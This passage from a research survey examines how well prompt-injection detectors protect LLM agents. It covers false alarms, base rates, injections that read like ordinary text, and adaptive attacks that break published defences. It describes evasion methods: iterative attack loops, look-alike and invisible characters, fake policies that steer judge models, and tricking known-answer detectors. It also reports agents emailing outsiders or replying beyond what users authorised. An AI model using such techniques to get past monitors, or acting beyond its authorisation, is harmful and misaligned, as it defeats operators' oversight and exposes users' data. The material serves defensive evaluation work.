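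Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no particular connection to attacks. The model then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked them.

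The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99% of these sentences, and Protect AI v2 flagged 43%. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged only one of the 339, but it also caught just 28% of the attacks in a separate test. A model that flags almost nothing will always do well on NotInject, so low rates for newer safety models also call for caution. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the sentences, while another model, Granite, flagged 2% of those with one trigger word and 11% of those with three.

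Li and Liu built PIGuard, which they first called InjecGuard, to reduce over-defence (*PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). After an initial round of training, they gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and its detection of attacks rose from 76% to 77%.

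In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the sentences with three trigger words and removed those words. Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%, and Protect AI v2's fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. Trigger words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms on this set and about half of Protect AI v2's. Three other detectors still flagged between 48% and 87% of the sentences afterwards, so trigger words cannot be the main cause of their false alarms.

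A fix for false alarms that works on one kind of text may not work on another. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained classifiers and tested them on harmless prompts about security. One classifier scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, but it flagged about a third of the security prompts from public collections. Adding harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts they had written in a similar style, but many remained on the public prompts. No threshold brought the false-alarm rate on the public prompts below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above.

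Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so ordinary text should cause fewer. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a public competition to get injections past an email assistant's defences, reports a more realistic test. The organisers set their detectors' thresholds on synthetic emails, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5%. On 1,000 real emails from Enron, the text classifier raised no false alarms and the judge flagged 5.0%.

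### False alarms caused by formatting

PIGuard flagged a short confirmation that a password had changed, as well as 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Formatting seems to be much of the cause of these false alarms, which trigger words don't explain. Tool outputs come with field names, brackets and other markup that rarely appears in chat prompts. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and the share of injections it caught barely changed. Removing tables, badges and links from software documentation lowered its false-positive rate there from 24.6% to 5.6%.

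Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results, instead of using a generic label, reduced its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Changes like this require no retraining, so it makes sense to try them before replacing a detector.

They don't make a detector accurate on unfamiliar text, however. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate, and Protect AI v2 caught 13.2%. The more specific label reduced Sheltron's detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% at the same false-positive rate. Removing markup lowers the scores of many harmless outputs, but a few still score as high as the injections, and those few determine the threshold.

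### Scores on unseen datasets

Researchers usually test a classifier by mixing several datasets, training on most of the examples and testing on the rest, so the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts that included jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. Fomin trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

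In the usual test, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.996, meaning that a random malicious text had a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the classifier on the others and testing it on that one. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the classifier put 88 in 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order instead of 4. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

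One possible explanation is that classifiers learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets contained only malicious texts and five contained only harmless ones. The Enron emails, for example, were all harmless, so a classifier could lower its loss by treating anything that looks like office email as safe. Fomin also trained a classifier on the same activations to name the dataset a text came from, and it was right 89% of the time.

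Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that these shortcuts cause the drop. Removing the 14 clearest ones from a related classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources did not close the gap.

Mozilla.ai's comparison has the same weakness. Its attacked texts were emails and tables from BIPIA, but its harmless texts were chat prompts from a different collection, so a detector could do well by distinguishing documents from chat. Format had a large effect on Sentinel, which caught 82% of the attacked emails and 2% of the attacked tables. Liu's method avoids this problem because the harmless and injected outputs come from the same tools.

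Fomin also tested detectors that other developers had released. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and Protect AI v2 caught 8% with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model used as a judge caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, depending on which of four prompts it was given. The prompt that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt the model also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

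Detectors that check a record of the agent's tool calls can have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several such detectors on a synthetic benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. None did better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. A monitor trained on neither benchmark reached 0.930, so the problem is avoidable.

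Better training data and larger models can also help. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on one group of datasets and tested them on another. At a 1% false-positive rate, its 8-billion-parameter detector caught 94.8% of injections, its 184-million-parameter version caught 43.2%, and the best earlier detector caught 20.4%. This is good evidence that a detector can work on unseen datasets, though some of the test attacks followed the same templates as the training attacks. The data also excluded tool calls, so the result may not hold for agents.

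### When injections are rare

In the imagined service with 100 injections among 100,000 tool outputs, false alarms outnumbered correct flags by about fourteen to one. The ratio gets much worse when injections are rarer, even for a good detector. Suppose one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector matches Horizon-Labs's result on AgentDojo, catching 82% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. In a million outputs, it would flag 82 of the 100 that contain injections and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 82 of its 10,081 flags, or 0.8%, would be correct.

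The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If r is the share of outputs that contain injections, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

The next table applies this formula with the detection rate fixed at 82%.

| Share of outputs with injections | Precision at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 89% | 99% |
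| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 8% | 45% |

The table overstates precision at low false-positive rates, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer injections. The large detector from Jacob and colleagues caught 94.8% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. With one injection per 10,000 outputs, its precision at the 0.05% rate would be about 9%.

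Most published tests don't show this effect because attacks make up a large part of the test data. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. When they assumed that 2% of runs were attacked, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

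Mozilla.ai's comparison shows how much precision depends on the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts. PIGuard's precision was higher on tables (88%) than on emails (79%), mainly because the table test had twice as many attacks. Both tests used the same harmless prompts, and the reported figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them each time.

AUC has a different weakness, which is that it averages over all thresholds, including many that flag too much harmless text to be useful. Among the earlier detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, the first version of Prompt Guard had the best AUC, 0.874, but caught only 12.8% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. InjecGuard caught 20.4% at the same rate, despite its lower AUC of 0.765.

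A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example above, it catches 82 of 100 injections, and whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each flag. A quick second check is much less disruptive than stopping the task. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents encounter injections, and the rate probably varies a lot between an agent that reads public web pages and one that reads a company's own records.

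If one output in 10,000 contains an injection, the detector in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008% for half its flags to be correct. Liu's tests are too small to show whether any detector achieves this. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. Confirming with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is no higher than 0.008% would take roughly 37,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm.

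An operator with a busy agent can collect 37,000 outputs from its own traffic. Without labeling them, the operator can use the share that the detector flags as an upper limit on its false-positive rate, since some of the flags may be correct. If one output in 10,000 contained an injection and the false-positive rate were 0.008%, the detector would flag about 0.016% of outputs, twice its false-positive rate. To get a closer figure, someone would have to check the flagged outputs, only about six of the 37,000.

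## Why injections that read like ordinary text go undetected

Some injections contain nothing that a detector could learn to flag. In an example adapted from a test case in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), an online marketplace uses an agent to settle disputes, and one tool output states that the authorised refund total is $1,074.99. If the line comes from the marketplace's own order record, the agent should refund that amount. If the buyer wrote it as evidence in the dispute, and the order record authorises only $899.99, the line is an injection that would cost the marketplace $175. If the user only wanted to know what the buyer was asking for, the buyer's line is harmless and the agent should repeat the figure.

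A classifier that reads only this line must give it the same score in all three situations. At any threshold, the classifier either flags the line when it is true or passes it when it is false. More training doesn't help, because it teaches a detector which features separated past attacks from past harmless text. Whether this line is an injection depends on who wrote it, what the user wants and what the agent will do with it. Real tool outputs contain some clues, such as a sender's address or a field name, but a detector would also have to know which source is authoritative about refunds.

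Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a similar problem with 4,200 pairs of work emails, each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a revised supplier agreement. The colleague claims in one version that company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and remarks in the other that an automated reply would be fine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian counted the claims of authority as attacks. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.59 and the original Prompt Guard 0.43, where 0.5 is chance.

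The test is a little unfair to Prompt Guard 2, because Meta trained it to flag explicit attempts to override instructions. A classifier trained on these pairs might well learn to detect claims of authority, but it would then flag true claims too. What the agent should do also depends on the user's request rather than on the clause. It should reply to neither email if the user asked for a summary, and to both if the user asked it to confirm receipt.

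### Getting past the detector and persuading the agent

An injection that passes the detector still has to work on the agent:

P(attack succeeds) = P(passes the detector) × P(agent complies, given that it passed).

Milder wording usually makes an injection more likely to evade detection, because it removes the features that detectors have learned to flag. But it can also make the agent less likely to comply, because compliance may depend on an urgent tone or a claim to speak for the user.

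*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tests five attacks on 949 AgentDojo cases, with and without Protect AI's classifier. The table converts the paper's percentages for one agent model, Qwen3-235B, into counts.

| Attack | Successes without a detector | Successes with the classifier | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| Fake system notice | 28 | 4 | 14% |
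| Fake conversation turns | 162 | 0 | 0% |
| Urgent note in the user's name | 357 | 70 | 20% |
| Lee and colleagues' own attack | 526 | 118 | 22% |

The plain request kept the largest share of its successes but hardly ever worked in the first place. The urgent note lost four-fifths of its successes but still succeeded about four times as often as the plain request. With the other three agent models, the plain request also kept a larger share of its successes than Lee and colleagues' attack but succeeded far less often.

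The last column is only a rough guide to the first factor because it leaves out attacks that would have failed even without a detector. Some of the blocking was probably indiscriminate, since the same classifier flagged many harmless outputs in Liu's test.

A model's skill at detecting injections does not show whether it will follow them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages containing injections, most of them based on ones found on real websites. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection when carrying out a task.

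An attacker can sometimes keep both factors high by giving the agent a plausible reason to act. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email read like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and its list of action items included sending an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. OpenAI says classifiers placed in front of an agent don't usually catch attacks this developed, but it gives no detection rates.

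### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

Lee and colleagues designed their own attack to hide the agent's action from the user, not to hide the planted text from a detector. They call a successful attack covert if the agent's final reply gives no sign of it, which they checked using GPT-4o.

Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 successful runs of the four older attacks. In 68% of the covert runs, the agent returned to the user's task after completing the attacker's. In 71% of the other runs, the agent stopped after the attacker's task and reported that task. An agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last, so they wrote an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task.

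They tested it against five defences. The next table averages their results over four agent models.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Covert successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 29.1% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool outputs | 37.9% | 21.1% |
| Markers around tool outputs | 44.4% | 29.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 28.0% | 23.0% |
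| Task Shield, which checks each proposed tool call against the user's task | 10.1% | 8.9% |

The classifier reduced attack success more than any other defence. But about two-thirds of the attacks that still succeeded were covert, the same proportion as with no defence. An operator therefore can't rely on users to notice attacks the classifier misses.

### Detectors trained on chat

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests injections that avoid overt commands. It has 215 scenarios across 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce, in which the user's request leaves some detail unspecified. In one, the user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. A note in the record, written like an audit-log entry, gives a different address for such summaries. The agent sent the summary to that address, which belonged to the attacker.

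Without a detector, the success rate of these attacks ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Those rates are higher than a random set of scenarios would give, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios that had already worked at least partly on another model.

Existing detectors caught few of the 133 attacks in the test set. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model caught none, and WildGuard, a safety model for chat, caught 1.5%. Protect AI's classifier caught 9.8% but flagged 13.6% of harmless outputs, so it was more likely to flag a harmless output than an attack.

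Dingeto and Leeney attribute the failures to the detectors having been trained on chat. The wording of the attacks must matter too, because when Liu tested the same small Prompt Guard 2 model on AgentDojo's tool outputs, it caught more than half of the explicit commands. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) found a similar divide in tests for web agents, where some detectors caught explicit instructions fairly well but largely failed on attacks without them.

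Training a detector on tool outputs can greatly improve its ability to catch injections without overt commands. Dingeto and Leeney fine-tuned a small classifier, AgentRedGuard, on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless examples. It caught 99.2% of 133 attacks from services left out of its training and flagged none of 110 harmless outputs.

The classifier still relies on surface features. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small model because the attacks share "repeated surface signatures", such as audit-log markers and governance footers. Two language models wrote the training attacks, and detection fell to 85.5% and 90.0% on attacks written by two other models. The harmless outputs came from runs without such footers, so the test doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag a company's genuine compliance notice.

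### Task tampering

Zhang and colleagues study what they call task tampering, in which an injection leaves the user's task in place but changes its result. They define an injection as planted text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not the text contains an instruction.

Their benchmark has 90 cases in which an agent works as a company assistant, maintains an open-source project or settles marketplace disputes. The attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor, contributor or buyer. Each user request specifies what determines the decision, such as the order record in the refund case.

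For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks that make different claims but aim for the same harmful outcome. They ran 1,343 of these on five agent models. One defence was the DRIFT system's isolator, a language model that removes text that conflicts with the user's request from tool outputs.

| Target of the planted text | Refund example | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, detection and removal |
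|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Asks for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Cites a false policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | Warns that a smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Claims the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Observation | Claims the displayed total leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
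| State | Gives the higher figure as the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Detection and removal cut the success of objective attacks by 84%, but cut the success of state attacks by only 35% and observation attacks by only 23%. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, the isolator completely removed 78% to 85% of objective attacks, but only 26% to 34% of observation and state attacks.

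The formula's second factor also mattered. When attacks on the first four targets got past the isolator, GLM-5 followed 3 of 79 (3.8%), compared with 14.1% without a defence. Perhaps the attacks mild enough to pass were too mild to persuade the agent. Observation and state attacks showed no such drop. GLM-5 followed 14.4% of those that passed, compared with 10.7% without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks that passed worked about as often as they did without a defence, whatever their target.

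The gap between targets doesn't seem to come from particular phrases. Even after Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attacks to get past a separate detector, objective attacks remained among the easiest for the isolator to detect.

Even without a defence, the attacks had an average success rate of just 17.0%. But every request helped the agent by making clear what it should base its decision on, something real users rarely spell out.

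### Why the same weakness causes false alarms

In each of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*, at least one tool output contains a harmless instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a shop asks the customer to verify an account with a one-time password sent by email, and an invitation to a code repository contains an instruction to click a link.

If a developer lowers a detector's threshold until it catches a politely worded injection that asks the agent to open a link, the detector will probably flag a genuine invitation as well. *AgentDyn* found that, with GPT-4o as the agent, detectors either blocked most of the agent's work or let most of the attacks through.

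| Detector | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |

The low attack success rates in the second and third rows are poor evidence of accurate detection, because an agent that can read almost nothing is hard to hijack. Prompt Guard 2 let the helpful instructions through but stopped less than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

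*AgentDyn* attributes the loss of utility with the Protect AI and PIGuard detectors to their inability to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Task length may explain much of the loss. Both detectors flagged about 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, few of which contain instructions. At that rate, a task with seven tool outputs, about the average in *AgentDyn*, would have an 8% chance of finishing without a false alarm. *AgentDyn* also returns web pages as HTML, and markup alone can raise a detector's score.

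### What a judge gains from knowing the task

One reply to the argument from surface features is to give the detector more information. If its input includes the user's request for a summary, the detector can infer that the agent shouldn't answer the email about the supplier agreement. DRIFT's isolator does this by comparing tool outputs with the user's request. Across all the task-tampering attacks, it reduced the average success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, and agents still completed 98% of tasks when there was no attack. It removed legitimate content in fewer than 5% of the runs examined.

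*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check the agent's next action against the user's request and the earlier steps. Many of the training examples have the same earlier steps but differ in the agent's next action, so the model can't rely on suspicious text in the history. Other examples use the same tools for harmless work. On AgentDojo and *AgentDyn*, the guard reduced average attack success by 77.3% and utility by 2.8 percentage points.

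Models don't always use the request well, though. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B requests that authorised it only to read emails. It still replied to about half of the emails, whether or not they claimed authority.

Agents are less likely to follow such requests when the user sets explicit limits. In another of their tests, a colleague's message combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, but in only 12% when the user had said that external messages needed approval. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 34% to zero. These results are for agents, but a judge built on the same models could make similar mistakes.

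The judge can miss a false fact that fits the task. In the refund case, the user wants the dispute settled, the buyer's evidence concerns it, and the agent proposes a refund. Only the amount is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested two defences that check proposed tool calls, and these blocked fewer than 10% of the harmful calls because the agent was using the right tool with the wrong value. A judge could catch the error if it read the order record and treated it as more authoritative than the buyer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detectors should check a source's authority in this way.

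Sometimes a false claim leads to a harmful action only much later. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address in its long-term memory and uses it when the user later asks to write to the colleague. A judge that screens the incoming email has no suspicious action to detect, and a judge that checks the later message has only an action that matches the user's request. Torres and colleagues found that about 98% of their planted texts reached the agents' memory and about 60% later affected the agents' behaviour.

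In other cases, the agent has no record to check. One of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Suppose the judge sees exactly the same evidence whether the approval is real or invented. It must then allow the refund with the same probability, p, in both cases:

share of false claims allowed = p

share of true claims blocked = 1 − p.

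The two error rates add up to 1 whatever the value of p, so a stricter judge that misses fewer injections raises the false-alarm rate by the same amount. A more capable model does no better, because its input lacks the information needed to tell an injection from ordinary text. OpenAI similarly compares detecting such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof doesn't show how often agents face such cases. That depends on what the agents can verify. A digital signature can confirm who sent an email, and a company's approval system can confirm the department head's decision. Each check covers only some claims, and an agent that asks the user about the rest no longer works on its own.

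## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of the detection rates above come from static attacks, but a real attacker can see an injection fail and write another. Suppose a detector catches 82% of injections, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, and an attacker writes ten versions of one request. If each version independently had an 18% chance of passing, there would be an 86% chance that at least one passed. In practice the versions aren't independent, because rewordings that share a feature the detector has learned to flag will probably all fail. But an attacker who works out why they failed can remove that feature from the next version.

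A defence also looks stronger than it is on a fixed test set if its developers trained it on similar attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that defences that stop nearly all attacks on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new ones.

### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps.

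1. Propose one or more candidate injections.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the method of proposing candidates in light of the scores, and start again.

A person can run this loop by hand, or a language model can run it by reading its earlier attempts and writing new ones. How fast the attacks improve depends on what the attacker can see. With full access to a model's weights, the attacker can calculate how a change to each token would affect the output. With less access, the attacker can send queries and read the model's scores, or see only its final answer. The attacker may have more access to the detector than to the agent it protects. Anyone can download PIGuard or Prompt Guard 2 and study it in full, even if the agent runs on a closed model.

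*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) shows what full access allows. It tests detectors of jailbreaks, not injections. A standard automated attack searches for text that makes the model's desired reply more likely, and the resulting text looks so odd that detectors catch it easily. The adaptive version minimises a sum of two terms:

−log p(desired reply) + penalty for detection.

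Including the penalty reduced detection to almost zero. A developer who tests only the standard attack could therefore mistake a weak detector for a strong one.

Many tests fall between static and adaptive. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) collects 2,000 injections for each of two models. It replaces 53 failed injections for one model and 234 for the other with revised versions that worked. The simulated attacker revised them using only the agent's behaviour, without seeing a detector's score. Such a test shows how well a detector catches more persuasive injections, but not how well it catches ones written to evade it.

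### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injections, and broke most of them with success rates above 90%. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Four were ordinary detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's commercial product, Model Armor. A fifth detector, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool outputs, so MELON flags an injection.

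The test covered these five detectors on 80 AgentDojo cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the injections, and a second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The attacker also received the detector's flag and, if available, its confidence score. The table counts an attack as successful if the search found at least one working injection within 800 queries. The other columns are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except where the heading names GPT-5 Mini.

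| Detector | Benign utility | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 |

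PIGuard did much better than the other detectors. It also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed, so it probably blocked some attacks by accident. That can't fully explain its result, because Protect AI's classifier reduced task completion just as much and stopped only 10% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 barely affected task completion, but it stopped almost no attacks and lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 26%. Meta's own AgentDojo test had found a much larger reduction in attack success.

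Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than against Gemini, both with each detector and without one. The agent's model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded slightly more often with Protect AI's classifier than without it, but this is probably an artefact, because Nasr and colleagues excluded some cases for that detector only. In those cases, the classifier had misclassified the secret the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it.

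They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated search succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the participants attempted, while at least one participant succeeded on every combination. The best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%, so much of the participants' advantage over the search came from having many people try.

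The competition provides weaker evidence of how much a detector slows attackers down. For five of the six agent models, a larger share of submissions succeeded against Prompt Guard 2 than with no detector. This is more likely because of who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted a working attack than because the detector helped attackers.

Many of the successful injections were not obviously harmful, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector that saw them out of context could not flag them without raising many more false alarms. But a careful reader who knew the user's request would notice most of the published examples. In the ones that passed the four ordinary detectors with Gemini as the agent, the user had asked who was attending an event, and a note in the calendar entry told the assistant to email someone else. The note could pass for office procedure if read alone,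 but nothing in the user's question called for an email. These injections were therefore easier to recognise than the false refund total in the marketplace example.

Adaptive attacks also work against web agents that look at screenshots. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, put deceptive pop-ups on copies of ten real websites and rewrote them in response to each defence. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its weights, and could try at most ten rounds. Averaged over 21 set-ups, about 92% of attacks achieved their final goal, such as making the agent download a file. This average covers warnings in the agent's prompt as well as detectors, so it doesn't measure detectors alone. The attack also put the harmful web address in the page's code, where a detector that reads only the screenshot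 could not see it.

### Text that the agent can read and the detector can't

The easiest way to evade some classifiers is to change an injection's characters while keeping its wording. Look-alike letters, accents and invisible characters change the tokens that a classifier receives. A small classifier may not have been trained on such tokens, but the agent's much larger model has been trained on enough unusual text to recover the meaning.

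Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested twelve kinds of character change on 476 injections. They also tried eight methods that replace or misspell the words that most influence the classifier's score. The table shows the share of injections that each detector missed, averaged over the methods. The version of Prompt Guard tested was Meta's first.

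| Detector | Unmodified | Characters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil's classifier | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |

Protect AI v1 missed 77% of the altered injections, but it also missed 62% of the originals (first column). Prompt Guard's result is much more striking because it caught almost every original. Most character changes hardly affected Protect AI v2, but changes to words got two-thirds of the injections past it. A buyer's ranking of Prompt Guard and Protect AI v2 could therefore depend on whether the buyer tested character changes or word changes.

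Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure whether the altered injections still worked. Some word changes affected the meaning, as when a request for "sensitive" information became one for "specific" information. The evasion rates are therefore upper limits on how often an injection would both evade the detector and still work. Character changes are the easiest of these problems to reduce, because ordinary code can remove invisible characters and convert many look-alikes before the detector reads the text. There is no similarly mechanical way to undo word substitutions.

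### Judges that read the attacker's text

A judge receives its own instructions and the suspicious text in a single prompt, so it might follow an injection that a classifier could only score. An attacker can therefore write part of the injection for the judge, for example by imitating the judge's rules. In *Jev as a judge*, written for the software company Datadog, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) showed that fake classification policies could steer the decisions of a judge called Jev.

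Developers can mark where untrusted text begins and ends. Wang and colleagues, who built AgentWatcher, credit such markers for its resistance to the adaptive attacks they tried. In some of these attacks, another model read the monitor's reply and rated from 1 to 10 how well the injection had evaded the monitor, and the attacker tried to raise that score. The result is encouraging, but the developers were testing their own defence, and they say that strong adaptive attacks remain very hard to stop.

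Results from agents give reason to doubt that markers will protect a judge. Spotlighting, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, also marks text and tells the model how to treat it. Their adaptive search succeeded in 99% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting and in 100% without it. A judge has a narrower task than an agent and may be harder to distract, but it uses the same kind of model to interpret the markers.

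### The flaw in known-answer detection

Known-answer detection, which treats a missing secret key as a sign of an attack, once looked like a way to use this weakness for defense. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found it the most effective of five detection methods, and DataSentinel later refined it.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the design. The instruction to repeat the secret key is in the same prompt as the screened text, so an injection can get the model to output the key even though the attacker doesn't know it. The detector checks only whether the key appears, and it can appear whether the model followed the developer's instruction or the attacker's.

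For an injection designed this way, the detector can miss the attack by either route:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε₁ is the probability that the model follows the developer's instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injection. Fine-tuning the model to be easier to hijack, as DataSentinel does, lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. The detector catches such an attack only when the model follows neither instruction properly. If the model always followed one or the other, ε₁ and ε₂ would add up to 1 and the detector would miss every such attack.

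Choudhary and colleagues first tried 500 random keys, and DataSentinel's model output the key 94% of the time. They then injected seven kinds of task, with 600 test texts for each. DataSentinel detected between 1% and 13% of the injections for six of the tasks, and 54% for summarising, which its developers had used in training. The attacks also succeeded against the application's main model, at rates of up to almost 89%. Compared with the same model before fine-tuning, DataSentinel was about 1% better on older attacks and up to 88% worse on the new one.

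The test favoured the attacker, who knew the wording of the detector's instruction, apart from the key, and controlled the whole text instead of one field in a longer record. Both conditions are plausible, since the wording is public and an attacker can write an entire email.

Training the detector on the new attack would probably stop attacks that use the same wording. But the detector's model would then have to follow injected instructions in general but ignore any that ask for the key, however they are worded. Choudhary and colleagues doubt that training can cover every way of asking.

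Nasr and colleagues broke DataSentinel in a different way. They trained an attacker by trial and error, and it learned to redefine the task so that a request to judge a text's sentiment produced a verdict on whether the text was spam. They report that this bypassed the detector every time. Nearly all of the attacker's attempts early in training failed, but it improved quickly after finding a few that partly worked, so a short test could have made DataSentinel look secure.

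### A theoretical limit

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no fast filter can catch every harmful instruction. In their proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

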